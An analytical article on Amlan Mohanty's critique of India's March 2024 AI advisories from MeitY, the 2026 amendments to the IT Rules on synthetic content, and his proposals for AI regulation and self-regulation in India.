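# Amlan Mohanty on India's March 2024 AI advisory and the Digital India Act

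## What the March 2024 advisory required and how it was revised

Amlan Mohanty is an Indian technology lawyer and policy researcher who writes about how India should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He headed Google's public policy work in India before becoming a fellow at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai.

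On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still in testing. On 15 March, it dropped that requirement but kept most of the others. Mohanty criticised the revised version. Later work addressed the broader questions of when India needs new AI rules and whether they belong in the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the country's main internet law.

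### The IT Act, safe harbour and advisories

That statute is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which PIB, the government's press bureau, describes as India's core law for cyberspace. It gives legal recognition to electronic records and digital signatures, and governs services that carry other people's content, known in the act as intermediaries. An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. This definition is very wide. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan lists telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes among the businesses it covers.

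Few of these businesses could operate if they were legally liable for everything their users post. Indian law therefore offers them safe harbour, which protects them from this liability if they carry out certain "due diligence" duties. MeitY set out those duties in the IT Rules of 2021. As the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024) explains in *Analysis*, Rule 3 requires an intermediary to tell users, in its terms of service, that they may not share prohibited material, which ranges from obscenity and defamation to impersonation, misinformation and threats to state security. It must also remind them at least once a year that they can lose access if they break these terms. An intermediary that skips these steps may become liable for what its users posted. Social media services with five million registered users in India are classed separately as "significant social media intermediaries".

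An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies how it understands their duties, or what it would like them to do. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm AZB & Partners took the same view of the 15 March letter in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the IT Act.

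A company would still be unwise to ignore the revised advisory. Tripathy points out that much of it restates Rule 3, which intermediaries had to follow anyway, so a company that ignores it may break the IT Rules, which the government can enforce. But Tripathy finds nothing in the IT Act that empowered MeitY to go beyond Rule 3, as it did most obviously in demanding permission.

### From deepfakes to Gemini

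MeitY's first letter in the series, sent in December 2023, concerned deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered recordings that pass for real ones. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had voiced concern about them that November. According to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023), the advisory told intermediaries to explain clearly to users what the IT Rules prohibit, including impersonation through deepfakes, and to make "reasonable efforts" to keep such material off their services. These requirements restated existing law. Some accounts, including JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), date the letter to 23 December, but MeitY's later correspondence and a government answer to Parliament both give 26 December.

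Two months later, the ministry changed its focus because of an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. A journalist had asked whether Modi's policies were "fascist", and the reply caused an outcry. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for electronics and IT, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and a breach of both the intermediary rules and criminal law. He did so on 23 February, a week before the new advisory, according to a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail as *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024). Google apologised to the government and described Gemini as "unreliable", according to CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*. MeitY also used "unreliable" to describe the models that would need its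 permission.

A general election was also weeks away. Both concerns appear in MeitY's letter of 1 March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The ministry complained that intermediaries were failing in their due diligence, and asked all "intermediaries / platforms" to ensure that their systems permitted no bias, discrimination or threat to the integrity of the electoral process.

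The permission clause required companies to get the explicit permission of the Government of India before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, large language models, generative AI, software or algorithms available on what MeitY called the "Indian Internet". Companies also had to label them for the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of their output.

Commentators have paraphrased the advisory's wording in several ways. The original phrase, "under-testing", most naturally describes a model still on trial, and JSA's lawyers wrote "under-trial". The replacement of 15 March used "under-tested/unreliable", according to Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*. "Under-tested" suggests a model that has had too little testing, which could include a finished product that "under-testing" might not cover. Chandrasekhar spoke of "untested"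 platforms. MeitY defined none of these terms. Tripathy notes that India had no testing standard for AI models, and no certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could have settled whether a model had passed. The ministry had also not explained what an applicant should submit or how officials would decide. Because even the most widely used AI tools make errors, a cautious company could have read "unreliable" as covering every language model on the market.

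### The backlash and the ministers' replies

Startup founders and investors objected within days, mostly on X. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory "a bad move by India". Martin Casado, a general partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote "What a travesty" and described the approval requirement as "anti innovation" and against the public interest.

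Other founders were more specific about the harm they expected. AchiverAI's *AI advisory not applicable to startups, minister clarifies after 'bad move' row* quotes Bindu Reddy, chief executive of Abacus AI, who predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through", and argued that such burdens help monopolies thrive. Pratik Desai of Kissan AI, who had been training a low-cost model to identify crop pests and diseases, called the news "terrible and demotivating" after four years of work on AI for Indian farming. Critics also revived the phrase "licence raj", the name for the permit system through which Indian governments once controlled private industry.

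Lawyers and journalists had other objections. The Wire (2024) asked which rule or law the ministry had issued the advisory under. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

Chandrasekhar responded on X on 4 March that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms" and that startups would not have to ask for permission. The minister said that asking for permission, labelling a model and obtaining users' consent together formed an "insurance policy" for platforms, which consumers could otherwise sue. In a reply to critics, Chandrasekhar argued that IT and criminal law already imposed consequences on platforms that enabled or directly produced unlawful content, so their best protection was to label the product, get explicit consent and, for a major platform, get the government's permission before deploying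 something "error prone".

The first half of that argument is sound, since a warning label may well help a company if a misled user sues. The letter does not support the second half. MeitY did not promise in it that permission would protect a company from lawsuits or prosecution, so the requirement would have burdened companies without insuring them. It was also unclear whether the liability regime that Chandrasekhar invoked applied to AI models. As the Internet Governance Project pointed out, the IT Rules do not explicitly include them in the definition of an intermediary or a publisher, so a company might have challenged the advisory in court.

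The exemption for startups was unclear because Indian law defines neither "significant platform" nor "large platform", and AZB & Partners observed that a startup can have a very large user base. On the same day, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, described the advisory's scope differently. He said that it applied to social media platforms and not to platforms in healthcare or agriculture, and that it was not a "regulatory framework", only advice to "test your model before launching". This would presumably have reassured Desai, but neither minister's remarks changed the letter, which still covered all intermediaries and platforms and still contained the words "explicit permission".

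Size is also a poor guide to a model's reliability. The Internet Governance Project gave the example of Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before the advisory. Users soon found its answers full of inaccuracies and fabrications, but Krutrim drew far less attention than Gemini.

### The 15 March replacement

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout*, the ministry said it was acting "in suppression of" the earlier letter, evidently a slip for "supersession". Tripathy cites both letters under the same file number, so only the date reliably distinguishes them. MeitY's letter of 1 March and the law firms' accounts of its replacement compare as follows.

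| Matter | 1 March advisory | 15 March advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Explicit government permission for "under-testing / unreliable" models | No permission needed |
| Labels on models | Label on the possible and inherent fallibility of the output | Same duty, for "under-tested/unreliable" models |
| Consent popups | Platforms may use one to inform users | Platforms may use one, or an equivalent mechanism |
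| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) or violate the IT Act | Same duty, extended to other laws in force |
| Synthetic media | Label or permanent metadata on potential misinformation or deepfakes | Same duty, plus identification of whoever alters the content |
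| Status report | Due to MeitY within 15 days | No report |
| Compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

After the two deletions, companies no longer had to deal with the ministry, either to ask its permission before a launch or to report to it afterwards. The revision kept everything else and expanded two clauses.

One of the changes broadened the provision on unlawful content. The 1 March advisory referred to Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act. On 15 March MeitY added all other laws in force, which AZB & Partners called "expansive to say the least". An intermediary now had to consider whether someone could use an AI tool on its service to break any Indian law.

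The other is the clause on synthetic media, which law firms interpret differently. The 1 March text required a label or embedded data that either showed the content came from the intermediary's computer systems or identified the user, the intermediary and the "creator or first originator" of the misinformation or deepfake. On a literal reading, a plain "made with AI" label was enough. The revised clause covers users who later change the content. JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), reads this as an addition, so that a company must be able to identify both the first originator and anyone who modifies the material. AZB & Partners describe a narrower duty, to mark the content as the product of the intermediary's systems or to identify the user or computer behind a change, and do not mention a first originator. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan include the originator in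 their commentary but omit it from the 15 March column of their own comparison.

Building a system that traces who made and altered an image takes much more engineering than stamping the image. The IT Rules had required only significant social media intermediaries to identify first originators, and Tripathy recalls that even WhatsApp had technical trouble tracing the origin of messages.

Some of the reported changes are smaller than they look. IAPP's article says the second advisory added criminal prosecution to the consequences of non-compliance, but MeitY had already threatened intermediaries, platforms and users with prosecution on 1 March. JSA's lawyers write that the revision extended the duties from large platforms to all intermediaries, but the first letter already covered all of them. Only the ministers had suggested otherwise, and MeitY did not write their exemptions into the new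 text. MeitY does seem to have had big companies in mind. According to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*, it sent the revised letter to Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. But a startup claiming an exemption still had nothing firmer to cite than a minister's post on X, and both Tripathy and AZB & Partners treated the advisory as relevant to every intermediary.

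*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) takes a kinder view, treating the quick withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. Two weeks is fast for a ministry to abandon a licensing scheme, but MeitY did not use the time to fix the drafting. JSA's lawyers found "unreliable" and "under-tested" as unclear as before and could not tell which forms of labelling MeitY would accept. They also pointed out that a "consent popup" is odd when the clause covers only informing users, not obtaining their consent.

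MeitY made duties on synthetic content binding only in 2026, when it amended the IT Rules. According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, the amendments require intermediaries to remind users every three months, instead of once a year, of the consequences of breaking platform rules. Services that help people make or spread synthetic content must also warn them that unlawful use may lead to the disclosure of their identity.

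## Mohanty's objections to the revised advisory

Mohanty probably wrote *Beyond the AI advisory*, an essay of 5 April 2024 that criticises the revised advisory. CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, republished it in its newsletter without a byline, describing it only as a cross-post from "the author's personal blog". The evidence that Mohanty wrote it is circumstantial. CeRAI's profile page, *Amlan Mohanty*, lists him as an associate research fellow, and his own website links to a blog called Techlawtopia. The essay's proposals also resemble those in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a paper he wrote with Shatakratu Sahu, then a colleague at Carnegie India.

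Mohanty did not object to the government stepping in. He called the 1 March advisory "timely", given the wide use of generative AI tools and the approaching national election. In his view, MeitY had settled the most contentious issue by dropping the permission requirement. He also welcomed the clause telling platforms to warn users that they could face suspension and prosecution for generating unlawful content, because he thought such warnings were easy to implement and created friction that slows the spread of deepfakes. That assessment is generous, since Rule 3 already obliged intermediaries to tell users much the same thing, and a warning in terms of service that few people read creates little friction.

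Mohanty's four objections concern what remained in the revised advisory. A hypothetical company can illustrate them in practice. It offers users in India a chatbot that answers questions in Hindi and English and generates images on request. The company runs no social network, and MeitY has not written to it.

### Who had to comply

The company would first have to work out whether the letter applied to it. MeitY addressed all "intermediaries or platforms" but reportedly sent the letter to only eight large companies and services, which Mondaq lists. Mohanty took the recipients to be significant social media intermediaries. He argued that if MeitY meant to enforce the advisory only against social media, it should have said so in the text.

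He is right that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "platform". Tripathy points out that some platforms are not intermediaries, such as an online shop that sells its own stock. Tripathy's best guess is that MeitY used the word for other intermediaries, such as search engines, because trying to regulate anyone else could lead to a court challenge. Tripathy also treats ChatGPT as an intermediary, which would bring the imaginary company within the advisory.

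The company could not easily have checked the wording itself. Four days after the revision, Jha, Notani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Navigating AI Regulation in India* that the new text was not publicly available and that MeitY does not typically publish such letters.

Mohanty also asked why duties of fairness and transparency should apply only when a company deploys AI on social media, since problems can arise while developers are building a model. Jha and colleagues made a related complaint that MeitY applied the same standard to every kind of AI regardless of risk. They contrasted this with Singapore's draft framework, which divides responsibility according to how much control each firm has over the system. Tripathy, however, expected intermediaries to pass the duties on to developers by contract, by demanding warranties, audits and indemnities from the firms that supply their models.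 The chatbot company could do this too if it licensed its model from another firm and had enough bargaining power.

### Bias without a benchmark

MeitY told platforms to ensure that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of elections. Mohanty agreed that responsible companies should build guardrails that suit local law and culture, and that a model should be consistent about which prompts it declines. But fairness is subjective, and MeitY had supplied no technical guidance, evaluation datasets or safety benchmarks. He thought compliance was "near impossible" without them.

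A user might ask the chatbot, in Hindi, for a story about a doctor and a nurse. Hindi grammar requires a choice of gender in many sentences that would be neutral in English. Tripathy makes this point about Indian languages generally and concludes that developers cannot simply reuse their methods of testing for bias in English. If the chatbot makes the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, MeitY gave the company no way to tell whether it has permitted bias.

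A benchmark would help, but it would not solve the problem Mohanty identified. Any realistic test allows some errors, so a company could pass it and still fall short of the advisory, which bans "any" bias. The existing law was less strict. Rule 3(1)(b), as reproduced in Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, requires intermediaries to make "reasonable efforts" to keep prohibited material off their services. MeitY could have used the same standard for bias.

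The objection is weaker for the electoral duty, because a company can at least recognise a false polling date. Mohanty treats the two duties together, but Tripathy notes that the electoral one targets misinformation, which Rule 3 already prohibited.

For the longer term, Mohanty wanted the government to classify AI systems by function and risk, fill gaps in data and copyright law, and set up a framework for several agencies to coordinate their oversight. He proposed that, until then, the government encourage platforms to report their internal benchmarks so that independent experts could evaluate them. The chatbot company might publish how often its Hindi stories put women in junior jobs, and outsiders could criticise both the score and the test.

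This is a sensible way to start developing the yardstick that Mohanty found missing, and it is much less burdensome than requiring a licence. But companies would choose which results to report and could leave out the embarrassing ones. Mohanty also did not specify who the experts would be, whether they would see the test data, or what would happen to a company that did badly.

### Tracing who altered an image

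Mohanty objected to the requirement that platforms identify the user or service that had modified synthetic media, though he did not dispute that they should label it. He wrote that technical experts agreed that tracing the creator of a deepfake may not always be feasible, especially when the trail leads outside the platform. The CeRAI copy of the essay does not name these experts.

The strength of the objection depends on which of the law firms' readings of the clause is right. A company could easily label an image as the product of its own system, but would find it hard to identify the people who made and altered it.

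If someone uses the chatbot to generate a picture of a politician, edits it in another program and posts it on a messaging app, the company can record which account requested the picture and embed provenance data in the file. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes one open standard, Content Credentials, that records where a file came from and how it has changed. But the record is complete only if later programs add to it, it doesn't have to name a person, and a screenshot would not carry it. The company therefore has no reliable way to identify who edited the picture, and Mohanty's objection is correct if the clause required the company to do so.

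Text is harder still, because a user who copies a paragraph from the chatbot into an email leaves any metadata behind. The clause covered text as well as images, audio and video in MeitY's 1 March wording, and Inc42 reports that the revised version did too. Tripathy adds that the identifying data might count as personal data, in which case privacy law would apply.

Mohanty would have preferred measures to stop deepfakes from going viral. Such measures make sense for a social network, which controls how widely a post spreads, but would do little for the chatbot company, which has no feed.

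### The advisory's legal force

Finally, Mohanty objected that MeitY had presented the advisory as non-binding while seeking "compliance with immediate effect" and warning platforms and users that they might be prosecuted. He found no clear legal backing for the advisory in the IT Act and reported concern that it would discourage innovation.

Other lawyers shared his doubts about the advisory's legal basis. Jha and colleagues noted that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines an "advisory". The rules let MeitY issue advisories to publishers of news and curated online content, but not to intermediaries. Sinha argued on 6 March that an advisory can only clarify existing law.

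Sinha was discussing the first version, so some of those doubts no longer applied once MeitY withdrew the permission requirement. Sinha had asked, for example, what law allowed the government to protect a platform in exchange for seeking permission, and why startups should not get the same protection. Other points still apply to the revision, including the missing definitions of "platform" and "unreliable". Sinha also counted 17 pending petitions challenging the constitutional validity of the IT Rules, the binding rules behind the advisory.

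The threat of prosecution was narrower than Mohanty's summary suggests. In Lexplosion's account, penalties may follow if a company breaks the IT Act or the IT Rules, which is different from ignoring the letter. If the chatbot company is an intermediary and makes no effort to stop users from impersonating people, it may breach Rule 3(1)(b). A stereotyped story about a nurse probably would not breach the rule, which covers harassment on the basis of gender and "racially or ethnically objectionable" material, but not bias in general. The rule also doesn't require a label warning that a model can be wrong, so MeitY was least able to enforce its newest demands.

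A small company might not have known this, and a letter that mentions prosecution could well frighten a founder who has no lawyer. But Mohanty gives no example of a company that delayed or withdrew a product because of the revised advisory, so the chilling effect remains a plausible fear.

The chatbot company could easily meet much of the advisory by displaying a notice that answers may be wrong, updating its terms of service, marking its images and testing for the more obvious biases. But it could not honestly promise that its model was free of all bias, or that it could identify everyone who later altered its images.

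### Why MeitY changed course

Mohanty saw the two advisories as an "unfortunate back and forth" that showed the need for more consultation. Nachiappan praised the government's agility and thought it preferred responding to problems as they arise to regulating too early. In Nachiappan's view, the revision returned responsibility to AI firms and signalled that officials would not supervise them closely, though the government could still intervene if AI tools fuelled misinformation.

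The two judgements are partly compatible, since a government can correct a mistake quickly and still be at fault for making it. Nachiappan criticised the first advisory for much the same reasons as Mohanty, including its unclear scope and undefined terms. But a letter that demands immediate compliance on bias and labelling fits poorly with self-regulation. Nachiappan's evidence from investment is also weak. The chipmaker Nvidia announced its partnerships with the Indian companies Reliance and Tata in September 2023, six months before the advisory, so they cannot show that investors approved of how MeitY handled it.

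Mohanty and Sahu anonymously interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars for their November 2024 paper. One official offered a different explanation, suggesting that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. If true, this might explain why a ministry that professed a "light touch" suddenly asked companies to seek permission before launches.

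The official's claim is worth knowing about, but it is thin evidence. Mohanty and Sahu do not name the agency, report a second source or say whether the official saw the decision being made. An official sympathetic to MeitY would also have had a motive to blame someone else for an embarrassing episode. The letter can be explained without an outside agency, because MeitY's own junior minister had publicly attacked Gemini a week earlier and defended the permission requirement afterwards. The paper does offer some support for the idea of a divided government, since another official complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI risks.

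### The binding rules of February 2026

Almost two years later, MeitY turned parts of the advisory into law through amendments to the IT Rules, which it notified on 10 February 2026 and which took effect on 20 February. They cover "synthetically generated information", which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes as audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that it seems real and is likely to pass for a real person or event. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* adds that the amendments exclude text-only content and routine good-faith editing.

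An intermediary whose service helps people make or share such material must use technical measures to block unlawful kinds, such as child abuse material and deceptive depictions of real people, and must prominently label the rest. Significant social media intermediaries must also ask users to declare whether their uploads are synthetic, and check the answers. Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the word "prominent" replaced a draft requirement that the label fill 10 per cent of the visual area.

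MeitY took a more modest approach to tracing. Intermediaries must embed permanent metadata or another record of provenance, including a unique identifier, and CMS notes that they must not let anyone remove it. Singh reports that this duty applies "when possible", which partly addresses Mohanty's point about feasibility. Neither account mentions a duty to identify everyone who later alters a file. The chatbot company would therefore have to label and tag its realistic images, but not find the person who edited the politician's picture elsewhere.

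The amendments did not address the bias objection. CMS lists AI content labels, unique identifiers and automated tools as the parts of the advisories that MeitY codified. The fallibility labels and the ban on bias are not on that list, so they remain advisory.

The new rules have a statutory basis, which the advisory lacked. According to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*, MeitY issued them under section 87 of the IT Act, which lets the government make rules. An intermediary that breaks them can lose its safe harbour.

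MeitY has since tried to give its advisories similar force. Until now, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). Under a draft Rule 3(4), published in March 2026, they would have to follow MeitY's advisories to keep their safe harbour. Each advisory would have to state its legal basis and define its scope, according to Mondaq's *From safe harbour to command-and-control*. These requirements would answer two of Mohanty's objections for future advisories, but the rule would also give officials much more power. Human Rights Watch objects in *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) that officials could set the conditions of safe harbour through a wide range of executive documents, instead of relying on a court order or formal government notification.

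In August, an official said MeitY might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry was still issuing advisories in December, when it called on platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported.

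### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

The February rules apply where "an intermediary offers a computer resource" that can produce synthetic content, but they do not settle whether a company that offers only a chatbot is an intermediary. A lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu in 2024 that the IT Act's categories were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, argue that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on what it does with a particular record. The IT Act's definition covers services provided "with respect to that record", which they take to mean a record that exists independently of the service. When a user of X asks its chatbot Grok to comment on someone's post, the post already exists, so Grok's reply could qualify as a service relating to it. A standalone chatbot fits the definition less well,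 because users type prompts only to make it generate something new. If prompts were enough, almost any software that processes user input could claim safe harbour.

On the other side, MeitY's rules describe AI tools as things that "enable, permit, or facilitate" the making of content, which suggests that the user is the author and the company only supplies the tool. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh take this argument seriously, but point out that ministry rules cannot widen a definition that Parliament wrote into the IT Act. A court could narrow the rules or strike them down as they apply to chatbots, or deny a chatbot company safe harbour in a particular case.

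They expect the question of whether a chatbot company is an intermediary to come up mainly in private lawsuits. A person defamed by a chatbot would want to show that the company was not an intermediary and so could not claim safe harbour. But the government and the platforms both have reasons to avoid the question in disputes over synthetic content. That may underestimate the government's willingness to dispute intermediary status. In September 2026 it questioned Meta's status over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

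## When Mohanty thinks AI needs new rules

Mohanty criticized how MeitY had regulated AI in its March 2024 advisory. Eight months later, in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, he and Sahu considered whether India needed new AI rules at all. They concluded that it needed some, but not a general AI law for now, and that the government should first find out which harms existing law doesn't cover.

### The evidence behind the paper

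Mohanty and Sahu drew on seventeen anonymous interviews, published documents, and several months of public and closed-door discussions.

Interviews like these are good at showing what people disagree about, and anonymity helps. One executive said the government did not trust big technology companies enough for self-regulation to work, which few executives would say under their own name. The interviews are much worse at showing how common a view is. Mohanty and Sahu report that no industry representative they spoke to supported a standalone AI law, but their account of the method does not say how they chose the seventeen interviewees or how many came from industry. Readers also cannot check whether a lawyer who saw no need for new rules had clients who would have to obey them. And although some civil society representatives expected women, gig workers and other marginalised groups to suffer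 most from AI, the interviews were with policy specialists.

The people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in government, industry and civil society broadly agreed that India did not need a comprehensive AI law yet, that existing law could handle many of the risks, that some risks might need new rules, and that the government should encourage self-regulation in the meantime. But they disagreed about how well current laws would cope, whether self-regulation was enough, and which binding rules to introduce and when. The consensus settles little, because a government would have to answer those questions. The test Mohanty and Sahu propose for answering them is their own recommendation, and they do not present it as part of the consensus.

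### A test for new rules

They start from the principle that the government should tie any new rule to a specific market failure, such as harm to consumers, abuse of market power, harm to people outside the transaction, or a seller who knows much more than the buyer. They then sort AI risks into three groups.

A risk needs no new rule if there is no evidence of consumer harm or another market failure, or if existing law is adequate. It also needs none if public spending would work better than regulation, as with retraining people who lose their jobs to AI, or if the problem is not yet pressing. Mohanty and Sahu put the existential threat from artificial general intelligence in this last category, but that judgement needs frequent review because the technology changes quickly.

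Other risks call for a clarification or a targeted amendment, because existing law broadly covers them but does not make clear who must comply. New rules are for market failures that existing law would not fix, even with a modest adjustment. Mohanty and Sahu recommended that the government carry out a gap analysis to find the AI harms that existing laws miss, with help from the Department of Legal Affairs and the consumer affairs ministry. They did not sort every risk themselves.

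Misleading advertising is the easiest case. If a startup advertises an app as better than a dermatologist at spotting skin cancer without having tested it, the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 already applies, whether or not the app uses AI, so Mohanty and Sahu see no need for a new rule.

Mohanty and Sahu put deepfakes in the middle group. A person who circulates a fake video to ruin someone's reputation may break provisions on impersonation, obscenity or defamation in the IT Act and the criminal code. It is less clear when the company whose model made the video, or the platform that carried it, is also liable. Mohanty and Sahu therefore wanted regulators to clarify whom the existing rules cover and in which cases. MeitY later went further, imposing new duties in its February 2026 amendments.

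Mohanty and Sahu see automated decisions about individuals as the main candidate for new rules. A bank's software might reject a loan application without the applicant learning that software made the decision, or why. They suggest a right to object to such decisions, a right to compensation when someone misuses AI, and transparency duties for certain systems.

In one table, the authors list discrimination by AI hiring tools among the harms that existing laws can address, citing statutes on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste. But in their roadmap, they give rights against algorithmic discrimination as an example of a new rule. The two positions are compatible if the problem is that rejected applicants can't use discrimination laws when they don't know how the decision was made. But the authors don't say this explicitly, and their example of the harm is an American lawsuit over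 hiring software. By their own standard, India would need local evidence before legislating.

Mohanty and Sahu do not apply the test to the permission requirement of March 2024, so the result here is an inference from their criteria. MeitY could have pointed to a real market failure, since many users may not know that chatbots make things up. But a label addresses that directly, and MeitY also required one. The IT Rules already prohibited misinformation. MeitY's letter and its ministers' replies did not show that these measures would fall short, or what an official's approval would add. The permission requirement therefore fails the test. The labelling duty does better, and could qualify as one of the transparency obligations they favour if MeitY put it in a binding rule.

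Mohanty might judge a permission requirement differently if it covered a much narrower class of models. In the April 2025 paper *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, he wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI would probably need binding rules.

The market-failure test is least useful where there is no market. One activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI needed immediate attention because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights, and called for a review of facial recognition in public services. A wrongful arrest caused by a faulty match is a serious harm, but "market failure" describes it poorly. Mohanty and Sahu count law enforcement among the high-risk uses of AI, yet their roadmap contains no specific safeguards for AI used by the state.

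### Six to twelve months of self-regulation

Mohanty and Sahu recommended that India rely on self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months. Companies would make voluntary commitments on safety testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and industry bodies would write codes for different sectors and kinds of firm. Regulators would gain expertise by working with companies, and the industry would develop basic norms before the government imposed further requirements.

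The authors do not explain how they arrived at that period. Earlier in the paper, one legal expert suggests that policymakers spend six to twelve months applying existing laws to AI to see where those laws fall short. The wait makes most sense if the government uses it for that work, because otherwise it would learn little during the year.

They argued against binding rules partly because of cost. They had no estimate for Indian businesses, so they cited the European Commission's figure of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for complying with the EU's AI Act. They also doubted that the Indian state could enforce new rules well. Interviewees described a lack of technical expertise and investigative powers, late or unclear guidance, and inconsistent enforcement.

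If officials are too weak to enforce new AI rules, they may also struggle to enforce the existing laws that Mohanty and Sahu rely on for advertising and deepfakes. The authors proposed remedies, including an AI safety institute to supply expertise and either more resources for MeitY or a new regulator.

Under co-regulation, industry and government share the work of setting or enforcing standards. Mohanty and Sahu advised against it until it had worked in other fields, although many of the experts they interviewed said India needed it urgently and that it might be the best way to handle high-risk uses.

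They gave three reasons. First, people in India confuse co-regulation with self-regulation, and many bodies that call themselves self-regulatory operate under strict government oversight. Second, existing arrangements suffer from poor governance, conflicts of interest, a lack of financial independence and a government unwilling to give up authority. Third, the government had rejected several proposals from the online gaming industry, which left that industry without a working system.

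This is a fair account of a bad record, but much of it counts against the government's conduct rather than co-regulation itself. Conflicts of interest are at least as serious when firms regulate themselves. The authors' condition could also delay co-regulation for years, because the success of co-regulation in AI would depend on reforms in industries such as gaming.

Mohanty and Sahu proposed giving the government legal powers in advance, so that it could respond quickly if self-regulation failed. These powers, whether under the IT Act or a new law, would let it specify which AI companies a rule covers, create rights for citizens, and impose duties such as testing, audits or human oversight on any class of company.

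The government would need evidence of a market failure to use these powers, but the authors do not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. This omission is serious because a ministry that had just demanded that companies get permission for "unreliable" models, without defining the word, might not have found the condition very restrictive.

### Objections to self-regulation

Some interviewees rejected self-regulation outright. One argued that the people who stand to profit from AI should not decide its future. Mohanty and Sahu don't answer this objection directly, but they quote supporters who thought that firms would behave well to win government contracts, and who pointed to India's success with self-regulation in digital advertising. They also report the argument that even startups would join voluntary frameworks, because these are "low-effort promises" that make them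 look serious. This argument is less reassuring, because a low-effort promise is weak evidence about the company that makes it.

Mohanty gave a fuller answer in April 2025, when he wanted the government to start the process, help draft the codes and endorse them, so that companies would not be writing the rules alone. The government could reserve public contracts, grants or access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for firms that signed up. Transparency reports, voluntary audits and parliamentary hearings would put pressure on firms that broke their commitments. He disclosed that he consults for organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings.

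These proposals are sensible, but they do not fully fit his own definition of self-regulation, which requires that firms be free to stay out. A company that depends on government contracts has little choice but to sign a commitment required for bidding.

Another interviewee said that self-regulation does little to separate good actors from bad. The 2024 paper contains no reply to this, and Mohanty's incentives do not solve the problem because they only influence firms that want what the government is offering. The operator of an anonymous deepfake app wants neither a public contract nor a certificate. Criminal law still applies to such operators, but voluntary codes place no further limits on them.

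Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, similarly argues that responsible companies may carry the burden of compliance while bad actors avoid it. Malhotra also cites MIT Technology Review's assessment of the pledges that AI companies made to the White House. The magazine found progress on two technical measures, watermarking and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but glaring failures on consumer protection and the use of personal data without consent.

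Waiting for evidence also means that someone has to be hurt before regulators act. One legal expert told Mohanty and Sahu that regulation should be based on risk, because evidence of harm comes only after the harm has occurred. Academics wanted regulators to intervene where AI could do irreversible damage. Mohanty and Sahu respond that evidence of past harm helps regulators estimate future risk, and that the powers they propose would let the government act swiftly. They also acknowledge that delay has drawbacks, though these are hard to quantify.

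Requiring evidence of a market failure before the government can use its new powers works reasonably well for frequent, limited harms such as unfair loan decisions, where early cases can prompt a rule that protects later applicants. It does not work for a rare catastrophe, because the government would have to wait for that evidence before acting. Mohanty's later exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is better because it allows binding rules based on how bad the harm would be.

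### The guidelines of November 2025

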